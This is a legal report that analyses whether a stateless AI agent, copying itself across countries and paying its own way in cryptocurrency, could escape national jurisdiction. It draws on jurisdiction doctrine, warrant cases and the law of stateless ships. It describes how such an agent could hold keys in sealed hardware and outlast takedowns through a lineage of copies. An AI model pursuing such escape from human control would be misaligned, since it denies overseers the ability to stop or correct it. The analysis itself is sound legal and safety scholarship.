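# Could a Stateless AI That Moves Between Computers Escape National Jurisdiction?

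## The question, the terms and a worked case

National jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make law for people, things and events, to judge cases about them and to compel obedience. Most of what states govern, such as a person or a factory, is in one place at a time. Software built on artificial intelligence (AI) differs in two respects. First, a trained AI model is a computer file, so identical copies can run at the same time on machines in several countries. Second, a program that uses such a model to act, called an agent, can work for long periods without a person directing each step. It can browse websites, write and run code, trade, and pay for services.

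Some lawyers and computer scientists worry that an AI could run in many countries, belong to none of them, and end up beyond the reach of every state. This worry mixes the question of whether any state has the right to apply its law to such an AI with the question of whether any state can in practice stop or seize it. The answers can differ. A state may have the right to try a thief but be unable to get hold of him because he has fled to a country that will not hand him over. A state can also seize someone without having the right to, for example by sending agents to kidnap him abroad.

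### Three meanings of "stateless"

Under the 1954 Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons, a stateless person is someone "not considered as a national by any State" under that state's law (UNHCR, 1954). Statelessness therefore depends on each state's law, not on what the person feels or claims. The convention applies to human beings, but if its definition is extended to software, a stateless AI is one that no state treats as its national or registers as its own.

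People also use "stateless" loosely for something that no state can control, which writers on AI tend to call "sovereign". *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design that starts from existing technology, uses "sovereign" for an agent whose autonomy comes from the infrastructure it runs on and not from a policy that someone chose. That infrastructure is the blockchain, a shared record kept by thousands of independent computers so that no single party can alter it or switch it off. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes money: its "self-sovereign" agent acquires and spends the resources it needs to keep running, without continuing human participation. Neither definition mentions nationality or needs to, because an AI with no nationality, and so stateless in the legal sense, would still be entirely within a state's power if it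 ran only on a laptop in a police station.

Programmers use the word in a third way. For them, "state" is stored information about what has happened so far, and a stateless system keeps none between requests. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines HTTP, the protocol on which the web runs, as stateless in this sense. The service through which developers use Anthropic's Claude models is also stateless by default. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer resends the whole conversation with every request. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic store the conversation, but a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. This meaning of "stateless" is unrelated to nationality, but if a model keeps nothing between requests, an identical copy in another country can take over in the middle of a conversation, provided that it receives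 the same history.

From here on "stateless" by itself has the legal meaning, and the computing sense always carries a label.

### What a running AI consists of

"The AI" refers to several things that need not be in the same country. The main one is the weights, a file of numbers, set by training, that determines how the model behaves. Anyone with this file and enough computing power can run the model, but the weights do nothing without other software. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risks, counts an AI as having replicated itself only when it has set up a complete working replica elsewhere, which requires copying the weights, the application code and the runtime environment (the supporting software the code needs).

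An agent that works over weeks also needs a memory: notes, records and past conversations, usually stored in ordinary files outside the weights. Two agents with the same weights but different memories may be doing different jobs.

The host is the person or company whose machines run the software. The operator, if there is one, is the person or company that sets the AI running and directs it. A single host may spread the work widely. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that even one conversation with a language model can jump between many chips around the world, and that an AI with no computing power cannot run at all.

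An agent's independence depends on its access to computing power, which costs money and usually requires an account, a password or a key. Qu and colleagues write the condition for a self-funding agent as E[R] ≥ C. Here R is the agent's revenue over a given period, such as a day or a week, E[R] is the revenue it can expect, and C is what it spends in that period on running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. An agent that meets the condition needs no sponsor. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes the same kind of agent from the perspective of property law, as a program that receives payments, pays its own server and access fees, and invests in new capabilities.

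Ordinary banks want to know who their customers are, which is a problem for software. Cryptocurrency avoids this problem because whoever has the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it. Normally a human could read and use that key too, but Hu and Fangting explain how to prevent this. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot look into. If an agent generates its key inside one, it can sign payments there, and nobody, including the person who launched it, can extract the key or sign in its place. The agent stops when its wallet is empty, but anyone can restart it later by topping up the wallet.

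### Moving means copying

An AI "moves" from one computer to another by being copied, unlike a traveller. The Second Circuit described how such transfers work in *Capitol Records, LLC v. ReDigi Inc.* (2018). ReDigi, an American company, ran a marketplace where people could resell songs they had bought from iTunes, and record companies sued it for copyright infringement. On appeal, the court explained that in an ordinary transfer, the receiving machine makes a copy of the file while the original stays intact on the sending machine. If the connection breaks, the sender can try again.

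ReDigi had built its system to avoid this. Its software cut a song into blocks of about 4,000 bytes, copied each block into temporary memory, deleted that block from the seller's disk and sent it on, so that the complete song never existed in two places at once. The company compared the process to a train leaving one station and arriving at another. The Second Circuit held that storing the song on ReDigi's server still placed it in a new physical object, which made it a reproduction under the American Copyright Act, whatever had happened to the original. The ruling does not settle where a file is for legal purposes other than copyright, but the same engineering applies to a file of weights.

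An AI that "moves" from Ireland to Singapore has sent a copy to Singapore. The Irish copy keeps running unless someone deletes it or stops paying for its machine, so a move usually adds one more country with a copy in it. For Qu and colleagues, what persists is a lineage of copies, each able to earn money and reproduce further, and the lineage survives as long as new copies start faster than anyone takes old ones down. (The section on seizure covers the evidence on how far present systems can do this unaided.) Arbel and colleagues draw a more awkward consequence for lawyers, which is that it may be unclear which AI did a given act, or how many AIs there are, because AIs can copy, split and merge.

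### Jurisdiction, and two kinds of international law

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, sets out the division as it stands in the Restatement (Fourth), an influential American summary of the law of foreign relations:

- Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make its law apply to persons, property or conduct.
- Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to apply law to persons or things, chiefly through its courts and tribunals.
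- Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to use its power to compel compliance, for example by arrest, search or seizure.

Suppose a man in Brazil empties an account at a Canadian bank by fraud. Jurisdiction to prescribe concerns whether Canadian criminal law covers what he did. Jurisdiction to adjudicate concerns whether a court in Toronto may hear the bank's claim against him. Jurisdiction to enforce concerns whether Canadian police may arrest him in São Paulo. They may not do so without Brazil's consent, because a state may normally enforce its law only within its own territory. The categories matter because different rules govern each, and some of those rules are firmer than others. The Restatement says that customary international law (the unwritten law that grows out of states' settled practice) does not limit adjudication at all. Ryngaert thinks that it does, or at least that it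 could.

These are mostly questions of public international law, which governs what states may do to one another. Chesterman (2021) writes in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that international law primarily manages relations between states and only rarely reaches inside them without their consent. A bank that wants its money back must instead find a court that will take the case, and that court must decide which country's law to apply. Courts quite often apply the law of another country. The rules for choosing the court and the law are called private international law, though they are largely the domestic law of each country. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, treating the choice of court as procedure and only the choice of law as private international law. Many lawyers use the term for both, and this wider usage is more convenient here.

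### The escape argument

The idea that an AI might escape national jurisdiction predates the agents that now make it look practical. In *Mal-Who?*, Schnader (2019) imagined a malicious AI that existed only on networks, with no human directing it. Schnader asked what authority a state would have to stop it, whether it would be located where most of its servers were or where its data was, and whether it would have the nationality of its creators, if anyone could identify them. Two years later, Chesterman warned that harmful AI systems will not stay within one jurisdiction and that it may be "impossible to link them to a specific jurisdiction at all".

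That sentence can bear two readings. The link may be impossible to find, because the evidence is missing, or there may be no link in law to be found. When Chesterman discusses conduct that nobody can attribute to a state or any other actor, he treats the difficulty as practical, familiar from cybercrime, and he proposes a rule that the conduct of AI systems must stay traceable to an entity present in at least one state. Qu and colleagues also make the milder claim: regulation tied to a place or an entity "may be less effective" against agents that migrate. The stronger reading, on which the law itself runs out, needs an argument, and in full it goes like this:

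1. A state has jurisdiction over a thing only if the thing has a location in that state or has its nationality.
2. An AI that moves freely between computers has no settled location.
3. A stateless AI has no nationality.
4. Therefore no state has jurisdiction over a stateless AI that moves freely between computers.

The conclusion follows only if "location" in the first premise means the same as "settled location" in the second, and "jurisdiction" keeps one of its three senses throughout. The next section, on where software is, tests premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is true by definition, but the section on people, ships and satellites examines how much follows from it, and the section on legal personality examines whether an AI could acquire a nationality. The argument is about the AI itself and about rights, so separate sections cover pressure on the people and companies around it and the practicalities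 of seizure.

### The worked case

This report uses one hypothetical case throughout. A company in California trained a model. Someone copied the weights without permission, and copies now run on rented machines in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil. The AI earns cryptocurrency, which it controls with a key that only it holds, and spends it on its own running costs. No human directs it, so it has hosts but no operator. While doing business, it caused a loss to a bank in Canada.

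Parts of this already exist. Since 2024 a project called Spore.fun has run agents on sealed hardware. Hu and Fangting report that these agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to fund themselves and create successors. Some companies also sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency. But in April 2026 Qu and colleagues wrote that fully self-sovereign agents did not yet exist. They rank agents on four levels: those that a sponsor pays for, those that pay their own way but depend on a single host, those that survive by copying themselves across hosts, and those that also rewrite their own strategies and code. The AI in the worked case is roughly at the third level. This report covers real incidents, including those of 2026, when it discusses the people and companies around an AI.

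Several states have some connection to the AI system. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) considers how an AI system should work out what law to obey, and lists as candidates the places where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects are. In the worked case, the servers are in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil, the developer is in the United States, and the injured bank is in Canada. No deployer is known. The developer wants its model back, the bank wants its money, and the three hosts are being paid by a customer they have never met.

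## Where software is, and which states may make law for it

An AI's weights are stored on a disk, the running model occupies memory chips, and both are in a building in some country. The escape argument's claim that an AI that moves freely between computers has no settled location is therefore hard to defend as a claim about hardware. The AI in the worked case has copies in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil, so it has three locations at once. Only the line of copies as a whole lacks a settled location, because by next month there may be no copy in Brazil and a new one in Poland.

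The escape argument would be stronger for a file whose pieces moved so often that even the company storing them could not say which countries they were in. American courts have dealt with such a file.

### Google's scattered email

In August 2016 two magistrate judges in Pennsylvania issued warrants ordering Google to give the FBI the contents of four accounts. The suspects and their alleged victims were all in the United States. Google handed over the data it could confirm was on American servers and withheld the rest. Its network automatically moved some kinds of data between data centres whenever that was more efficient, so data could change country between the day investigators asked for a warrant and the day Google received it. The network also split some files, such as a Word document attached to an email, into pieces stored in different countries at the same time.

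Both sides agreed that the Stored Communications Act, the statute behind the warrants, applied only inside the United States. They disagreed about whether enforcing the warrants counted as applying it there. Google argued that the location of the data decided this, and relied on a 2016 appeal ruling in favour of Microsoft over email on a server in Ireland (see the section on people and companies).

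Magistrate Judge Rueter (2017) held in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google* that copying the data from a foreign server to California was not a seizure, because it did not meaningfully interfere with the account holders' possession. Google regularly moved the same data without telling them, and they could still use it. Rueter compared the copying to a police officer writing down a stereo's serial number, which the Supreme Court had held was not a seizure. The search would take place in Pennsylvania, because FBI agents would invade the account holders' privacy there by reading the messages. The usual alternative, asking a foreign government for help under a treaty, was not available. Lawfare explained that the way Google stored its data ruled it out, because Google could not say with any certainty which country's sovereignty was at stake.

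That August, a district judge, Sánchez (2017), affirmed the order in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google*. Sánchez's emphasis was slightly different, on where the provider was and where it would disclose the data, both of which were in the United States. A 2018 statute now explicitly requires American providers to disclose data in their control, wherever it is stored.

So two judges ruled on a file with no stable location by locating the search and the company instead. This approach has limits, because both judges were interpreting the same American statute, not international law, and no foreign state was objecting. Google also had staff in California who could retrieve everything from their desks, whereas an AI that holds its own key has no such staff.

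### The grounds on which a state may make law

The other premise to test is that a state has jurisdiction over a thing only if the thing is in that state or has its nationality. For jurisdiction to prescribe, this is wrong, and an ordinary cross-border crime is enough to show it. Schultz (2025), in *Personhood, Crimes and Criminal Liability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an American in Romania who hacks into a computer in Bulgaria and uses it to extort money from an Italian on holiday in Malta. Schultz asks where the crime took place and finds numerous possible answers. International lawyers would go through the recognised grounds:

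- Conduct on the state's territory. It is enough that the conduct began there or finished there. The American typed his commands in Romania, and the threat reached its target in Malta.
- Effects on the state's territory, when someone acts abroad and the harm lands at home. The owner of the Bulgarian computer suffered such an effect. The line between this ground and conduct "finished" in the territory is blurred, and lawyers often argue both.
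- Nationality of the actor. The United States may make law for what its citizens do anywhere.
- Nationality of the victim, which gives Italy a claim. This ground is the most disputed of those in the example, and states rely on it mainly for terrorism and serious violence.
- Protection of the state itself, for example against foreigners who forge its currency or spy on it from abroad.
- Universal jurisdiction, which lets any state punish a few crimes, such as piracy, genocide and war crimes, whoever commits them and wherever.

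Five states can therefore apply their criminal law to Schultz's extortionist without establishing where the malicious software was, and no state's claim excludes another's. The last two grounds for jurisdiction are old but narrow, and would not cover an ordinary fraud on a bank.

### The Lotus judgment

The classic authority on how far these grounds extend is a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court. On 2 August 1926 a French steamship, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish one, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch during the collision, for manslaughter. France objected that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey answered that it could prosecute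 unless a rule forbade it.

The court sided with Turkey. It reasoned that international law comes from the consent of independent states, so nobody may presume limits on their independence. States therefore had "a wide measure of discretion" to extend their laws and the jurisdiction of their courts to people, property and acts abroad. France had not proved that any rule removed this discretion for collisions. The negligence had also produced its effects on the Turkish ship, which the court treated as Turkish territory for this purpose. The court concluded that France and Turkey could both prosecute.

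The court applied the opposite presumption to enforcement. A state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Turkey could try Demons because he had come ashore in Turkey.

The permissive half of the judgment was contested from the start and has since lost support. The twelve judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case. Judge Loder, dissenting, argued that no state's criminal law can bind outside its territory, though he noted a tendency to make an exception for offences against a state's own security or credit. Another dissenter, Altamira, allowed exceptions for common dangers such as piracy and the slave trade. Later treaties on the law of the sea reversed the outcome for collisions, so that only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state may now prosecute. The prevailing view today is closer to France's,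 that a state needs a recognised ground for applying its law abroad, usually described as a genuine connection with the matter.

The strict half still holds, at least for police officers who cross a border. It is less clear for officials who break into a foreign computer from their desks. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, describes three camps. France and the African Union consider it a breach of sovereignty whenever a state accesses computers on another's territory without authorisation. Most Western states see a breach only if the access causes physical damage or loss of function, or interferes with government functions. Britain does not accept that such a rule exists yet, and the United States has avoided committing itself. Kurosaki thinks the law is moving towards the French and African position, which would make remote seizure of an AI harder to justify.

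The premise about location is therefore roughly right if "jurisdiction" means jurisdiction to enforce. The mistake in the escape argument is applying the premise to the right to make law as well.

### Did the internet need its own law?

Lawyers debated most of this about the internet thirty years ago. Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, argued that online communication was breaking the link between physical place and law. A website stored in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one stored in Belgium or Belize, and its users usually don't know where it is, so they get no warning, as they would at a physical border, that different rules apply. Online events, they wrote, happen "everywhere but nowhere in particular". If Minnesota may regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans can open it, then Singapore and Iraq may regulate American sites on the same grounds, and every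 site is subject to every state's law.

Johnson and Post thought this intolerable. They proposed treating cyberspace as a place of its own, with a border made of screens and passwords. The people who use and run each part of it would make the rules for that part, and territorial states would defer to those rules unless the rules harmed outsiders' vital interests.

Goldsmith answered two years later, in *Against Cyberanarchy*, that people in cyberspace are also in real places, and so are the people they deal with and sometimes hurt. Two parties to an online contract can agree on their own rules, but they cannot sign away the rights of a stranger whom they defame or defraud. Protecting such strangers is a large part of why states make compulsory law.

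Johnson and Post conclude that no state has a better claim than any other to subject online events *exclusively* to its laws. Goldsmith could accept this and deny that anything follows from it, because by the 1990s courts had given up the nineteenth-century idea that each transaction has one governing law, fixed by one place. In his example, reinsurers in London refused to sell certain cover to American insurers. This was lawful in England, but the US Supreme Court applied American competition law because the refusal had substantial effects in the United States. Such overlapping claims were already common in trade that had nothing to do with computers.

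State practice has mostly followed Goldsmith's view. The American Society of Comparative Law's notice *Extraterritoriality in Comparative Perspective* (2025) calls extraterritorial lawmaking "pervasive", with competition and data privacy among its main fields. No state has recognised cyberspace as a separate jurisdiction. But Johnson and Post did correctly predict that a company doing business online can find itself under the laws of dozens of states for the same act. They concluded that states would therefore have to restrain their lawmaking, which states have generally not done.

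An AI without an operator weakens one of Goldsmith's points, because his reply assumes a human or a company at each end of every transaction, and in the worked case there is neither at the AI's end. But the injured bank is still at the other end, and effects jurisdiction depends on where the harm falls. The lack of an operator matters more for enforcement, which Goldsmith says normally requires somebody with a presence or assets in the state.

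### Present everywhere, regulated by everyone

The law professor Matthias Lehmann accepts the consequence that Johnson and Post found absurd. Lehmann (2023), in *Extraterritoriality in financial law*, introduced the word "omniterritoriality" for technology that no longer fits the choice between territorial and extraterritorial. The argument concerns blockchains, and Lehmann, in *Digital Assets and PIL*, spells it out. The designers spread identical copies of the record over computers around the world, called nodes, to avoid a connection with any one state that might let it take control. The blockchain is therefore equally connected with every state, and, on Lehmann's view, present in every state. Any state that regulates it is regulating something at home, and has no extraterritorial reach to defend. (The Law Commission of England and Wales has since borrowed the word for a different argument,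 which the section on choice of law covers.)

If this is right, an AI with identical copies all over the world would give every state a claim to regulate it, which is the opposite of the escape argument's conclusion.

Lehmann (2024), in the lecture slides *Crypto Economy and International Law (I)*, requires a "genuine link", not just a trivial connection, and finds it in two facts: the nodes are spread over the planet, and people can reach the blockchain from anywhere on it. The nodes are the stronger link, because each is a physical machine that the state where it stands may regulate like any other. Accessibility is a much weaker link, since every public website has it. Equal connections to every state don't help, because they could all be equally weak.

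The United States has applied its sanctions to dollar payments between foreign companies on the ground that these payments usually clear electronically through New York. *New Paper on Currency-Based Jurisdiction in U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*, a post on the Transnational Litigation Blog, argues that this is not enough under customary international law, because effects must be substantial and a payment that begins and ends abroad does not disrupt the American financial system. If that is correct, a state cannot claim authority over a dispute between two foreigners merely because a computer on its territory holds one of several thousand identical records of their transfer. Brose reaches a compatible view from the investors' side in *Suing for a Bit(coin) of Justice*. Brose wants American securities law to cover more foreign crypto fraud, but advises courts to consider the purposes of the law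 rather than use a "nodular analysis".

Lehmann could reasonably answer that if a state needed a stronger connection to a system than every other state in order to regulate it, designers could escape the law everywhere by making sure that no state's connection was strongest. They could not escape a minimum threshold this way, because even a perfectly dispersed system has users and victims who live somewhere. The argument seems sound if it gives each state authority over the copies on its soil and over dealings with people there, but doubtful if it lets each state govern everything the software does anywhere.

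### When several states give conflicting orders

Even with a threshold, many states may qualify, and they will not all want the same thing. According to Lehmann, China banned cryptocurrency mining and the offering of crypto assets to its residents in 2021, while Switzerland lets small firms take deposits of up to a million francs without a banking licence to attract the industry. In the slides, Lehmann calls the result "worldwide legal chaos" and urges more coordination between states. These differences also hurt the stricter states, because business can move to the lenient ones.

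Goldsmith describes an early case of a company caught by such differences. In December 1995 the Bavarian justice ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service, for carrying discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not then block the groups for Germans only, so it blocked them for all its customers, in effect applying the regional ministry's rule worldwide.

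International law has no firm rule for deciding which state should give way. Under an older American restatement, which Johnson and Post relied on, states were not to apply their law where this would be unreasonable, and were to defer to a state with a clearly greater interest. The current restatement requires a genuine connection between the state and what it regulates, but does not treat weighing interests as a duty under customary law. In practice, conflicts stay manageable mostly because enforcement is limited. Goldsmith gives the example of Tobago, which can pass a law that claims to bind the whole world, but the law will matter only to people Tobago can reach.

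Suppose a court in Ireland orders the deletion of personal data in an AI's memory, and a court in Canada orders the same data preserved as evidence. A multinational company with offices in both countries would have to choose which order to disobey. An AI with no operator has no offices to raid and no director to jail, so the Irish host would face the conflict instead, and only so far as Canada could put pressure on a company in Ireland.

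### European laws that do not depend on where software runs

Legislators now write rules for software that don't depend on finding it, and two European Union laws are examples. Article 3 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main privacy law, covers any organisation with an establishment in the Union that handles personal data in the course of that establishment's activities, wherever the handling takes place. It also covers organisations outside the Union if they offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. A shop in Seoul that sells to customers in Madrid is covered even if all its servers are in Korea. The omniterritorial argument lacks a threshold like the one in the GDPR's preamble, under which a website's being accessible in the Union is not enough by itself to show an intention to serve people there.

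The AI Act goes further. Article 2 covers providers who put an AI system on the market or into service in the Union, wherever they are based. A provider is roughly someone who develops a system and then does either of these things. The Act also covers deployers, who use a system under their own authority, if they are in the Union, and providers and deployers in other countries if the system's output is "used in the Union". Suppose a clinic in Lyon sends scans to a contractor in India, whose AI system runs on machines in Singapore and returns a diagnosis. The software never enters Europe, but the Act covers the contractor because the clinic uses the output in France. The preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, while Article 2 refers only to output used there, so it is uncertain how far the Act binds a provider who never expected a European user.

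People and organisations cannot escape either law by moving servers. However, both laws place their duties on persons. The GDPR binds "controllers" and "processors", and the AI Act chiefly binds providers and deployers, all of which are defined as human beings, companies, public authorities or other bodies. If an AI ran itself, nobody would fill these roles, and it is not obvious whom the laws would bind.

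### Which states may make law for the AI in the worked case

A state's grounds for making law depend on what the law covers, so a state with a good claim to regulate the running copies may have a weak claim to make law about the bank's loss.

| State | Connection | Ground | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, Singapore, Brazil | A copy runs on a machine there | Territory | Law for that copy and its host; law for the bank's loss only if that copy helped to cause it |
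| Canada | The bank suffered its loss there | Effects, or conduct completed there; nationality of the victim as a weaker addition | Law for the conduct that caused the loss |
| United States | Someone copied the weights from a Californian company | Territory and effects | Law for the copying of the weights |
| The home state of whoever copied the weights | Nationality | Nationality of the actor | Law for that person's acts |
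| France, Germany and other EU members | People there may use the AI's output | Territory and effects, through the AI Act | Duties for a provider or deployer, if there is one |
| Any other state | A node there records the AI's payments, or people there can reach the AI online | Omniterritorial presence | At most, law for local machines and local dealings |

The entry for Ireland, Singapore and Brazil leaves out a problem of proof. Each state can regulate the copy on its own soil, but if nobody can tell which copy dealt with the bank, each may be unable to show that any of the harmful conduct began there. Canada does not have this problem, because its claim rests on where the harm occurred.

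The United States might also invoke the protective ground, arguing that the weights of a powerful model matter to national security. This argument has some support in an American rule that, as Kurosaki recounts, put export controls on advanced weights for the first time, for stated reasons of national security, although the government rescinded the rule in May 2025. But courts have normally reserved the protective ground for direct attacks on the state, and the theft of a company's product looks more like ordinary crime. The United States does not need the argument, because the copying took place from California.

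Existing grounds of jurisdiction therefore allow at least five states to make law for some part of what happened: the three where copies run, Canada and the United States. Canada has the best claim over the bank's loss, although it has no copy of the AI, no host and no known suspect within its borders.

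## Nationality, and what lacking it means for people, ships and satellites

The escape argument's third premise, that a stateless AI has no nationality, is true by definition. But the argument works only if having no nationality also puts the AI out of every state's reach. Lacking a nationality does not put people out of reach, and it makes ships easier to stop.

### What a stateless person lacks

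Nationality is a legal bond between a person and a state. It lets the state make law for what that person does abroad. The state must let its nationals in, and it issues their passports. It may also take up their complaints against other governments, which lawyers call diplomatic protection. In some countries, nationality decides which country's law governs a person's marriage or inheritance.

Much of the 1954 convention on stateless persons provides substitutes for these benefits. A foreigner who needs an official certificate, such as proof of being unmarried, normally gets it from their own government. Article 25 requires the country where a stateless person lives to arrange a replacement. Articles 27 and 28 cover identity papers and travel documents. Under Article 12, personal status depends on the law of the country where the person is domiciled or, if they have no domicile, where they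 live.

Under Article 2 of the convention, a stateless person has duties to "the country in which he finds himself" and must obey its laws. Article 29 forbids states to tax stateless people more heavily than their own nationals, which implies that states can tax them. A stateless man who robs a shop in Lyon has committed a crime under French law, and France can try him without finding out where he came from. If anything, he is worse off than a robber with a foreign passport, because no consul will visit him in prison.

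The convention's definition covers only human beings because the convention is about how people are treated. Its preamble concerns their fundamental rights, and its articles deal with religion, schooling, wages and housing. UNHCR describes the content as minimum standards of treatment. Calling an AI stateless because no state claims it does not give it these rights. It cannot demand a travel document or rely on Article 16, which gives stateless persons access to the courts.

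Most things have no nationality and don't need one, because they are subject to the law of the country they are in. A tractor in Poland, for example, is subject to Polish law. States give a nationality to only a few kinds of things, mainly ships and aircraft, and they register satellites for a similar purpose. These things go where no state has territory, so without some other link to a state, no state would be in charge of them. Ships are the closest precedent for a stateless AI, because some ships have no nationality.

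### Flags, real and convenient

Under Article 89 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the high seas. Order there depends on the flags ships sail under. Article 91 lets each state set its own conditions for giving ships its nationality, but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. Article 92 requires a ship to sail under one flag only, and gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with a few exceptions. A French warship that meets a Panamanian freighter in the middle of the Atlantic must therefore normally leave it alone. In *Lauritzen v. Larsen*, quoted by the campaign group Human Rights at Sea (2021), the US Supreme Court remarked that a state that grants its nationality to a merchant ship also accepts responsibility for it.

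Some states take this responsibility lightly. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) notes that a few small countries, such as Panama and Liberia, register a disproportionate share of the world's large ships, although the owners run them from elsewhere. The owners choose these "flags of convenience" to avoid stricter rules on safety, tax and working conditions. The requirement of a genuine link has not stopped them. *Interceptions in the high seas* (Deligiannis Virvos, De Lucia and Solski, 2026) reports that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has consistently held that other states cannot use the requirement to challenge a ship's registration. Nussbaum expects AI companies to look for lenient states in the same way (the next section covers companies that choose a home state).

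A flag of convenience may protect a ship less than its owner hopes. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explains that a flag state with no real connection to a ship will often let another country's navy board it. Panama appears to have done this in December 2025, when the United States intercepted the tanker *Centuries*.

Under Article 110, a warship may board a foreign ship on the high seas if there is reasonable ground for suspecting that it has no nationality. The boarding officer must check the ship's papers first and may search further only if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner is entitled to compensation. Swapping flags does not help a ship avoid these rules, because under Article 92 a ship that sails under two or more flags "according to convenience" may not claim any of them, and other states may treat it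 as having no nationality.

### *United States v. Marino-Garcia*

Article 110 concerns boarding, not whether the boarding state may then punish the people it finds. The best-known answer to that question comes from an American drug case, the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Marino-Garcia* (1982).

The US Coast Guard boarded the *Four Roses* 65 miles off western Cuba and about 300 miles from Florida. The ship had no nationality, although the crew gave its nationality as "Miami, Florida". It carried nine foreign crewmen and some 57,000 pounds of marijuana, and nothing indicated that the drugs were going to the United States. In a companion case, the Coast Guard found about 20,000 pounds of marijuana and four national flags on the *Lady Mark*. Both crews argued that American courts had no jurisdiction without some link between the ship and the United States.

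The court agreed that Congress had meant the statute to reach only as far as international law allowed. It reasoned that states leave each other's ships alone because every state has an equal right to navigate, and that the usual exceptions, such as harm to the intervening state or its citizens, override this protection. Stateless ships were "international pariahs" with no such right, so no exception was needed. The court relied on a British decision of 1948, *Molvan v. Attorney-General for Palestine*, which upheld the seizure of a stateless ship on the ground that international law cannot be breached if there is no flag state. The court concluded that any nation may subject a stateless ship to its jurisdiction without any further link to the ship. It upheld the *Four Roses* crew's convictions and reinstated the charges against the other crew.

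In 1986 Congress reworked the statute as the Maritime Drug Law Enforcement Act, which makes it very easy for a boat to count as stateless. The Federal Docket's *United States v. Pedro Nunez, et al* (2021) summarises a ruling that a boat was stateless because it had no flag, papers or identifying number and its passengers would not say who was in command. A boat can also count as stateless if it claims a nationality that the state concerned does not clearly confirm. In the Ninth Circuit case *USA v. Marin* (2024), Ecuador had told the Coast Guard that it could neither confirm nor deny a speedboat's nationality. The Coast Guard treated the boat as stateless, arrested two men and removed more than 1,000 kilograms of cocaine.

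### Any state, or only a state with a link?

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls the American position the "Any State Theory" in *Legal framework*. The rival "Nexus State Theory" requires a demonstrable connection between the ship and the state acting against it, such as the nationality of the crew or of the ship's real owner.

In 1982 the Eleventh Circuit wrote that commentators unanimously supported letting any state exercise jurisdiction over stateless ships, but commentators are no longer unanimous. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues list several leading scholars who require a link before a state may seize the ship, and one who would let the boarding state take the ship to port only to establish its status and that of the people on board. The wording of the convention supports these scholars. *‘Statelessness’ and Maritime Law Enforcement in International Law*, from the National Maritime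 Foundation, an Indian research institute, points out that Article 110 mentions only boarding and inspection. Other articles expressly allow arrest and seizure for piracy and unauthorised broadcasting, but no article does so for statelessness.

Supporters of the any-state view can answer that if states could only check a ship's papers and then had to let it go, stateless ships would be what the Eleventh Circuit, quoting an older work, called "floating sanctuaries from authority". The official American handbook on naval law takes the any-state view, stating that all nations have jurisdiction over stateless ships because no nation protects them.

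This reasoning leaves out the people on board. No state can complain about the treatment of a ship that has no flag state, but the people on it usually have nationalities, and their governments can complain about how they are treated. If an American court imprisons a Colombian for carrying marijuana that was never going to the United States, Colombia has an obvious objection. Even without the any-state rule, the ship would not be a complete sanctuary, because Colombia could prosecute its own citizen for what he did at sea. The case for requiring a link therefore seems stronger for punishing a crew than for detaining a ship, though courts and navies have not distinguished the two so clearly.

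### The tankers of 2025 and 2026

Recent examples come mostly from the "shadow fleet", hundreds of ageing tankers with obscure owners that carry oil in defiance of sanctions. Many use false flags, claiming the nationality of a state that never registered them or has removed them from its register. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) reports that the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, has identified 587 falsely flagged ships.

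In spring 2025 Estonia detained the tanker *Kiwala*, which was sailing under a false Djibouti flag. Later that year, when the ship was called the *Boracay* and claimed a Benin flag, French forces arrested its captain off the French coast. A French court convicted him in his absence in March 2026 for refusing to comply with orders. The National Maritime Foundation sees this as reversing the burden of proof, because once a warship's crew suspects that a ship is stateless, the captain has to prove that it isn't.

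States differ over what to do once they have confirmed a false flag, and some detain the ship. Sweden detained the *Jin Hui* in May 2026 and arrested its captain. Panama had removed the tanker from its register after the European Union sanctioned it, and the Syrian flag it then displayed was false. In June, according to Duane Morris' *UK* (2026), British forces boarded and detained the *Smyrtos* in international waters in the English Channel, citing Article 110.

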